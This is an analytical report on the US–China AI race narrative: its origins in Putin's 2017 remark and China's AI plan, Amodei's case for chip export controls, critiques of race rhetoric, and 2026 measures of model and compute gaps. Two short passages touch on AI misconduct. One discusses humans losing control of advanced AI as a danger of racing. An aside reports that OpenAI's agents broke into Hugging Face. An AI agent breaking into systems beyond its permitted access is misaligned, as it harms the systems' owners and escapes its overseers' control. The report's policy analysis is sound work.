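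The full passage is less threatening than the famous sentence, but it is hardly a call for restraint. The promise to share has the same weakness as the windfall clause, because Russia would have to keep it only after winning, when nobody could enforce it. The nuclear comparison also implies less sharing than it seems to, since Russia exports nuclear power stations but not nuclear weapons.

Putin approved a national AI strategy by decree on 10 October 2019, more than two years after the speech. The decree, published by the Kremlin (2019), required annual progress reports and funding in each budget from 2020 to 2030. War on the Rocks later judged that Russia was not a significant player in building AI infrastructure and other foundations, and had concentrated on disrupting how others used theirs.

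Elon Musk replied on Twitter on 4 September. He listed "China, Russia, soon all countries w strong computer science" and called competition between nations for AI superiority the "most likely cause of WW3 imo", as Fortune (2017) reported. He added that an AI might start the war itself if it decided that a first strike was the most likely way to win. Musk meant this as a warning about racing, but it also linked Putin's remark in a Russian classroom to China and world war.

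### What the retellings left out

Within days of the Chinese plan's release, some reporters had cast it as a move against the United States. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017) describes the plan's goals accurately, but the plan doesn't support the headline. The article itself is more careful, quoting a writer who thought that both countries could do well commercially but that spending on military AI, surveillance and basic science might decide which had more power.

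Prominent Americans then used the plan to argue that the United States was falling behind. MacroPolo names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who would later chair the NSCAI, and mentions senior military leaders and AI entrepreneurs who spoke of a new "space race". They had a point about China's ambition and about the United States, which still had no AI strategy of its own in April 2018 (Defense One, 2018). But the plan's headline goal left out China's admitted weaknesses, its plans for regulation and the large part that private companies played.

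In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete, according to a New Yorker report recounted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch. China's published plan doesn't describe such a project and so isn't evidence for one, though a secret project might have existed.

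News coverage dropped the context of Putin's remark even faster. AP kept his words on monopoly and sharing, but under a headline about ruling the world. WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* joked that students had received "tips on planetary domination". Musk tweeted in response to an article in The Verge. The Next Web's *Elon Musk says AI 'most likely cause' of World War III* (2017), which reported his tweets, said Putin had described AI as the clearest path to world domination. Putin had said that the leader in AI would rule the world, which is not quite the same as recommending AI as a way to rule it.

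Critics of the race narrative also helped spread the quotation by opening articles with it. Anyone who read only the first paragraph would come away with the view the author meant to question. The political scientist Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) opens with the warning about threats but leaves out the words on monopoly and sharing. The article then argues that AI is more like electricity than a weapon, and that if military AI grows out of commercial products, it may spread too quickly for any country to keep a lead. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) opens with an even shorter version before calling the idea of an AI arms race a mistake.

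### Whether the two texts started the race story

Talk of a race between the United States and China began before Putin's remark. Axios had written of an AI war in July, and on 3 August CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, posted a news article that compared China's reaction to AlphaGo with America's reaction to Sputnik. Horowitz credits Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics, and the remark may well have drawn wider attention to the subject. It could have applied to almost any pair of rivals, but Americans soon applied it mainly to China, even though Putin hadn't been speaking for China.

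The Chinese plan is a stronger candidate. It was an official document that set a date by which China meant to lead, and it showed a change in Beijing. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, also date the top leadership's close attention to AI from 2017. By November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were citing both China's goals and companies' competition for a small number of talented researchers as real changes behind the growing talk of a race.

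AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, helps explain the plan. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie, then the world's best player, in May 2017. Quartz reported that two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times anonymously that these defeats had influenced the plan's ambitions. Other evidence supports their account. Ding found that Chinese internet searches for AI rose more after Lee's defeat than at any other time in 2016, and that Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on the match that April. AlphaGo explains American alarm less well, because an American company owned it.

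The Pentagon had already announced its "Third Offset" strategy in 2014, which relied on new technology, including AI, to keep America's military advantage. Ding reports that China's armed forces followed the strategy closely and responded by investing more in AI. American analysts then cited that investment as a reason for concern. This looks like the security dilemma, and it began more than two years before either text appeared. Many people in Washington were therefore ready to read a Chinese industrial plan as a military challenge.

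The trade dispute probably did more to strengthen the race story than to start it. The United States didn't impose its main tariffs on Chinese goods until July 2018, when talk of an AI race was already common. Creemers and colleagues had noted in August 2017 that Chinese stakes in Silicon Valley start-ups had set off a debate over whether to widen the US government's powers to review foreign investments. The plan gave supporters of tighter rules new evidence, since it encouraged Chinese companies to buy AI businesses abroad.

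Some of those who repeated the story had money at stake. Transformer describes a sponsored article in The Atlantic, by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, that presented the contest as at least as important as the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. These financial interests help explain why China's target for 2030 was repeated so much more widely than the rest of the plan, though they don't make the claims false.

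Most plausibly, defence planners and investors were already describing AI as a race, the plan made such talk spread faster, and Putin's remark gave it a slogan. The order of events supports this account only loosely, because the chronology relies on a small number of articles. Researchers could test the account by counting how often American officials and newspapers described AI as a national race in the months before and after July and September 2017. If such talk was already rising steeply before the plan appeared, neither the plan nor the remark can have mattered much.

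## How the US–China race argument spread, and what it rests on

Americans have meant different things by a "race with China". In 2021 they mostly meant a contest over military technology and research, and in 2024 many meant a race to build AGI. By 2025 some meant a contest over whose chips and software the rest of the world would use. A policy that helps in one of these contests can hurt in another.

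### From a commission's warning to a slogan

After the 2017 texts, the NSCAI issued an influential official statement in 2021, warning that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, the commission asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. One of the people behind those controls, Jason Matheny, had worked at the NSCAI and studied threats to humanity's survival at the Future of Humanity Institute, which published the first race model, though this doesn't show that the model influenced the controls.

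Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes how people who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI came in this period to worry mainly that China might reach AGI first and gain what Triolo calls "unspecified advantages".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay series published in June 2024, that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage. He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy. Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman judged that most American politicians still wanted a general lead in technology, which a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

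In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched recent American ones at much lower cost. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) notes that Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, took up the phrase within days. CJR, an American magazine about journalism, found that much of the media coverage framed the release in similarly geopolitical terms.

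People drew different lessons from DeepSeek's R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought it showed that Trump was right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks said had hamstrung American companies. A House committee thought it showed that chips were reaching China despite US export controls. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that China now had one company near the frontier, alongside three to five American ones, and that its chances of staying there depended on how many chips it could get.

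In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House called it "imperative" to win the race, but some of Trump's advisers no longer meant a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction". Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, selling American chips to China can help the US win, but for anyone who expects AGI soon, those sales strengthen a rival.

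Both parties used this language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell ("we want to win against China") as well as Republicans. By 2026 some of it was as much moral as strategic. Quaggin (2026), in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*, reports that Senator Jim Banks spoke of "a moral race" and that Representative Brian Mast cast America as the superhero. Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins" on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his call to slow down. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump. But Trump's line does not define winning, so it does not help in choosing between the policies.

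### The case for staying ahead

Amodei makes a more careful argument, because he wants to keep ahead of China and slow down as well. It has four steps.

1. **Advanced AI may decide military power.** In the Wall Street Journal, Amodei (2025) and a co-author predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and able to do work such as designing new weapons that would take people months or years. A state with millions of such workers might overtake its rivals in many military technologies at once.
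2. **An authoritarian lead would be dangerous.** Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Aschenbrenner had feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent.
3. **China may not return restraint.** If democratic countries simply decline to build the technology, Amodei argues, they leave it to authoritarian powers.
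4. **Verification is hard.** Amodei wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones only as far as possible, and to take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

He concludes that the United States should stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. The controls are supposed to let the United States slow down without falling behind, because a country with a longer lead can use more of it for safety work. Aschenbrenner had made the same point when he wrote of being able to "cash in" parts of a lead.

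The first race model partly supports this. But a lead over China doesn't help an American company with a close American rival, so the plan also depends on companies in democratic countries slowing down together. The controls could also backfire if China is so afraid of losing that it gambles, as the laggard does in Stafford and colleagues' model.

American policy has since moved towards part of what Amodei asked for. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American technology. According to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries will need American licences to receive advanced chips. Washington had been adjusting such controls since 2022, so the timing doesn't show that Amodei persuaded anyone.

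### Beijing's reply

China's government answered Amodei within two days. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, adds that the commerce ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony".

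The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang raised the most serious objection, pointing out that Amodei needs China's cooperation for a global slowdown but wants to restrict China's chips in the meantime. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a think tank in New York, asked what cooperation on safety would look like under those conditions.

The two aims don't strictly contradict each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while American law still restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. But each side then had enough weapons to deter the other, whereas Amodei is asking China to slow down while behind and to accept staying behind. China might agree if it thought the danger was great enough, or if it got something in return, such as access to chips, which Amodei would withhold.

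### What supports each premise

The essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* divides the race argument into four theses and observes that people usually debate only one of them, treating the rest as background assumptions. Adding the assumptions behind chip controls gives six premises, with very uneven support:

| Premise | What supporters offer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI may decide military power | Forecasts of AI's abilities, and scenarios such as a perfect missile defence | Countermeasures or espionage might cancel the advantage |
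| A Chinese lead would be dangerous | AI's usefulness for surveillance and coercion | Unclear how large or lasting the lead would have to be |
| China would race whatever the United States did | Usually assertion | Little evidence of how China would respond to restraint |
| Nobody could verify an agreement | The difficulty of inspecting software | Large data centres may be easier to monitor |
| Chip controls can preserve the American lead | Estimates of chip production | Chinese developers remain close despite the controls |
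| The United States would use its lead for safety | Proposals by Aschenbrenner and Amodei | No law or agreement requires it |

The premise about chips has the most supporting data. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that democracies hold a large lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the paper cites an estimate that China's Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States could control.

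Yet Anthropic accepts that Chinese laboratories are still close to the frontier, which it attributes partly to smuggled chips and access to American computing power through foreign data centres. If that is right, closing these loopholes would lengthen the American lead. But the production estimates are also consistent with Chinese developers simply being good at working with fewer chips, in which case closing the loopholes would achieve less.

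The military premise has also had serious analysis, including *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes deterrence by sabotage, but it is harder to test. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy, engineers and logistics would stop mattering. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, Americans could hardly assume they would still control it. Supporters can reply that governments often prepare for threats they can't demonstrate. That justifies some preparation, but not confidence that every month of lead is decisive.

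The argument depends heavily on the third premise. If China would hold back when the United States did, racing gives up the better outcome in the assurance game. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that supporters of racing more often claim that China would race anyway than argue that winning is worth provoking it. By making that claim, they avoid having to weigh the harm that provocation could do.

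The claim that the race argument has less analysis behind it than the race models is therefore only partly true. Supporters of the argument have figures on chips, while nobody has measured the models' variables for enmity or the speed gained by cutting safety. The models are much more explicit about how a rival responds to restraint, but they derive that response from assumed payoffs, so an official can't use them to predict what China would do.

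### Studies of the rhetoric

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that talk of an AI race could be harmful whether or not there was one. They considered the risks of such talk and of a real race, such as corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and asked how AI researchers should respond. They discussed what might happen and did not measure how often anyone talked of a race or what effect it had. In a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Holland Michel (2023) listed the idea that AI development is a race among states as one of several entrenched assumptions that misrepresent the evidence.

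Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This claim is only about superintelligence and does not rule out ordinary competition over products, chips and military technology.

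Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues then examined technology companies as "power brokers" in an April 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*. Transformer's article, which one of them wrote, draws heavily on that research. It traces who told the story, in testimony, advertisements and policy submissions, and what they wanted:

- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan. It cited competition with China in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.
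- A website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.
- A group that Meta funds ran television and Facebook advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge.

These examples show that companies used the race argument to seek particular policies, but not that the argument worked, because officials who already distrusted China or disliked regulation might have made the same choices without it.

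Liu and Widder studied both countries. They compared what the US government, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet and users of two discussion sites, Reddit and China's Zhihu, wrote about DeepSeek in the months after R1 appeared. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia H800 chips, a weaker version designed to comply with American export rules. The chips meant something different to each group:

| | Official texts | Online discussion |
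|---|---|---|
| **United States** | A chokepoint that leaks | Nvidia's share price |
| **China** | A blockade that failed | China still depends on Nvidia's software |

DeepSeek's R1 seemed to need far less computing power than its American rivals. That could have led the US and Chinese governments to doubt that AI required ever more data centres, but neither changed course. Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race.

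Four groups looked at the same chip and came to different conclusions, which suggests that their existing beliefs mattered at least as much as the hardware. But the labels give only the main theme in each set of texts, and people who discuss AI models on Reddit and Zhihu are not typical citizens. Studying how people talk also can't settle whether a race exists, because officials could repeat a story for political reasons and still be right.

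### Whether talk of a race can start one

Many critics warn that the race argument could be self-fulfilling. In Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná argues that if each side assumes any restraint will let the other move ahead, speeding up looks rational to both. American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance, and China's progress then persuades Washington that it needs more restrictions. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, gives a similar warning. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, its contributors think the race story is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can make itself true.

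Whether this can happen depends on the game. Suppose each country thinks the other is 60% likely to be careful, and hostile speeches lower that estimate to 40%. In the assurance game, where the threshold was 50%, both will now rush, though their interests have not changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would have rushed anyway. Anyone who says that talk of a race is dangerous is therefore assuming either that the countries are not in a prisoner's dilemma or that talk can change what they want as well as what they expect.

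There is a little direct evidence that American race rhetoric affects the debate in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes a plausible way American rhetoric could weaken the Chinese officials and researchers most likely to favour restraint.

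The effects of race rhetoric are also hard to separate from the effects of policy. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. China would have reason to respond to the chip controls even if no American had called AI a race. The rhetoric has not made diplomacy impossible, since Trump and Xi agreed to a safety channel less than two weeks after Trump's remark about winning.

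Another essay, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma. The criticism seems fair where he presents chip controls as purely defensive, but it is less fair to his September plan as a whole, which includes an attempt to coordinate with China.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence might arrive soon and give its owner enormous power. They argue that this is why the United States should avoid a race, which would expose it to three dangers.

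The United States might lose a race for a decisive advantage, since at most one country can win it. This is a weak argument against racing by itself, because a country that holds back can also lose. It is much stronger if China isn't yet racing, because by starting a race the United States would create the opponent that might beat it.

A race might also cause a war. Governments would hand more military decisions to machines and have less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state that feared falling behind might automate its nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Both sides could misjudge who was stronger and go to war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues concede that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they note that the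 United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and argue that an AI visibly improving itself would be harder to dismiss.

The third danger, which past arms races did not have, is that humans lose control of AI altogether. Racing leaves less time and money for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. It also makes it harder for rivals to share what they learn. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone.

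Aschenbrenner answers that a comfortable lead is the best protection, because the leader can stop to do safety work and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues find two weaknesses in this plan. China would have to let the United States finish without starting a war, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with losses Americans could bear. Washington would also have to want to use its lead for safety work, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. The September accord and the safety channel weaken that point only slightly.

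Rendall and colleagues also argue that the stakes are too high to ignore a threat merely because it is uncertain. That is reasonable, but supporters of racing can say the same about permanent dictatorship. Because caution applies to both risks, a government has to judge how much racing adds to the risk of losing control of AGI, and how much holding back adds to the risk that a dictatorship builds it first.

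Their main recommendation avoids some of this dispute. They want the United States to do more alignment research, alone if necessary, and share the results, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. A government could do this even if it expected the race to continue, although sharing might occasionally encourage a rival to deploy a system it would otherwise hold back.

### Who gains from the argument

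Many of the people who make the race argument profit from it. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essays, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models. The company was preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed tighter controls, and Karpf notes that it was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), from the state-run People's Daily, makes this commercial motive its main charge. Chinese state media are not neutral either,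 since Chinese developers would gain if the controls ended.

A financial interest in the race argument doesn't make it false. Companies with different interests draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia, which sells them, says that America wins by sharing its technology. Both have a financial interest, yet one of them is probably closer to the truth, at least on whether to sell the chips. Aschenbrenner may have bet on data centres because he already believed what he had written. Anthropic has also given up some business by refusing, since September 2025, to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, though this also makes its models harder to copy.

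When nobody else can check people's claims, their interests affect how far to trust them. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to groups in earlier rivalries that had privileged information, stood to gain from confrontation and exaggerated foreign threats. Officials had no published evidence against which to test Altman's 2017 claim that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". By contrast, analysts can check an estimate of Huawei's chip production against factory output and sales, whoever paid for the estimate.

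## Is there a US–China race, and who is ahead?

The best American models are a few months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the United States has several times as much AI computing power. It is harder to say whether the two countries are racing, because the Chinese government's plans focus on spreading AI through the economy, while some Chinese companies openly aim for AGI or superintelligence.

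### How far apart the models are

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368.

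The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because no better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when a new model comes out, so an average is steadier than a single reading, which can mislead. Epoch AI finds that, on its own general index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026.

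The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimated that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

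How US and Chinese models compare depends largely on the test. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding weaknesses in software (84.5% to 83.8%) but scored far lower at turning weaknesses into working attacks (54.4% to 78.0%). *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers.

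### Why these are not gaps between countries

None of these figures directly compares the United States with China. Amazon's Ergo is also open-weight, and Raschka puts it 177 days behind the best closed models. Among open-weight models, then, the United States trails China by about three months. And some leading Chinese models are closed. Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, presenting it as a rival to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

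Counting from the day a company publishes its weights can also exaggerate China's lag. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). It published the weights 12 days later, so counting from 23 October reduces the lag at release from 64 days to 52.

Unreleased models could make the true gap larger. While Anthropic's pause on general releases lasts, Chinese developers could catch up with the best public American model without getting any closer to the best private one.

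CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, compares the two countries' models directly. It found China's GLM-5.2 about as capable in cybersecurity as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and less capable than the later Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI belongs to one of the rivals, but the British results support the same conclusion.

If American developers stopped, China could take more than three months to close a three-month lag, because a follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader. In Gan's model of a pause, a six-month lag took a year to close.

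### Chips, computing power and money

A developer with more computing power can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. Estimates of each country's share depend on what they count:

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 7 to 1 |
| The 500 largest AI supercomputers | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
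| Computing capacity in general | 46% | 21% | 2 to 1 |

The top row is an Epoch AI estimate from October, reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the supercomputer figures, which come from a United Nations scientific panel. The bottom row gives figures from Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, as reported in the state-run Global Times article *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026). Wu's figures are the least useful for judging frontier AI because they are not limited to AI.

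Epoch AI also estimates that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips. If those chips supply 10% of the computing power, the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. The American share is still growing and reached 78% of the AI computing power acquired in the first half of 2026.

China makes few advanced chips itself. A text from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million for the United States. The 4% figure that Anthropic cited matches the one in CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which is deliberately generous in assuming that Huawei produces two million chips. Both texts favour American dominance or export controls, but even if Chinese output were three times as high as they estimate, China would still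 depend heavily on foreign chips.

Smuggling makes it uncertain how many AI chips China has. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which a count of chips inside China would miss.

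The difference in spending is also large. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in a single year, an average of $163 billion each, about nine times Alibaba's annual figure.

American companies' advantage in chips does not stop Chinese models from spreading. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services also run Chinese models. If winning means that the world runs on American technology, as David Sacks defined it, then when a Chinese model runs on an American chip, the chip counts for the United States and the model counts for China.

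### What China wants from AI

China's 2017 plan did not set AGI as a goal, and later official plans still focus on putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% take-up of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 includes a national network to connect scattered computing centres. Li also cites a forecast by China Telecom's research institute that the country's use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, will grow 350-fold between 2026 and 2030.

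Some Chinese executives, however, say they are aiming for AGI or superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also named AGI as his company's goal. Such statements help companies attract money and researchers, in China as in the United States, so they are weak evidence of what the government wants.

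Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, describes the United States as running sprints and China as running a marathon. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise finds that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of constraints on the industry. If a lack of chips is all that holds China back, it might start a race to AGI as soon as it got them, but if it prefers to spread AI through its economy, it might keep doing so even with more chips.

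One reason to think China is racing is that it aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its developers also follow American releases within months, and some have copied American models or used smuggled chips. According to Rapley, China doesn't intend to slow down just because Americans fear losing control of their own systems. A government can end up in a race to AGI without naming AGI as a goal, because its companies build the most general models they can and the state could take over whichever project succeeds.

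The strongest evidence against a Chinese race to AGI is that Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. If the Chinese government expected a lead of a few months to decide a war, it would be unlikely to let companies share those weights with everyone, including the US military. But a developer that is behind has less to lose by publishing, and it may win users who would otherwise choose an American product. The government might stop allowing publication if a Chinese company took the lead.

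China's lower spending also seems inconsistent with an all-out race, though a shortage of chips could explain some of it. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that Washington's decision to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. If Beijing directed most of those chips to one or two laboratories, that would suggest a race to AGI, whereas letting them spread across factories, hospitals and many developers would suggest that its official plans reflect its actual aims.

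On present evidence, China is competing hard in AI, but nothing public shows a state programme to reach AGI first.

### What the two governments did in 2026

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Afterwards the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power station, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China would need to find out quickly whether it was an accident.

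On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and companies could get licences for open-source exports more easily. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies have to register exports of these technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

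The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe any. The Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement released after the talks mentions it, according to Voice of America. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House included this in its written account. The 2026 agreement is broader, but either government could more easily deny or reinterpret it.

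The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November. Companies now need a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule could widen the gap between the two countries' models. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. It is too early to test either forecast. US policy is also inconsistent, since Washington allows China to buy H200 chips while making it harder for Chinese companies to rent better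 ones.

Both governments are also recruiting partners. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, while 24 signatories have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and rare earths. These efforts make sense in a long contest over markets and standards, but they would matter much less to a government that expected superintelligence to decide the contest within two or three years.

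### Which signs of a race are present

Companies release better models every few months whether or not governments are racing, so progress alone is poor evidence of a race between states. Better evidence would be state secrecy around research, strict controls on technology, emergency spending, and official orders to give up safety for speed.

| Sign | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| State secrecy | Some, but companies still run the research | Little that is public |
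| Technology controls | Strict for some chips, but inconsistent | Draft rules with wide exceptions |
| Emergency spending | Enormous, but by companies | Much smaller |
| Orders to trade safety for speed | None public | None public |

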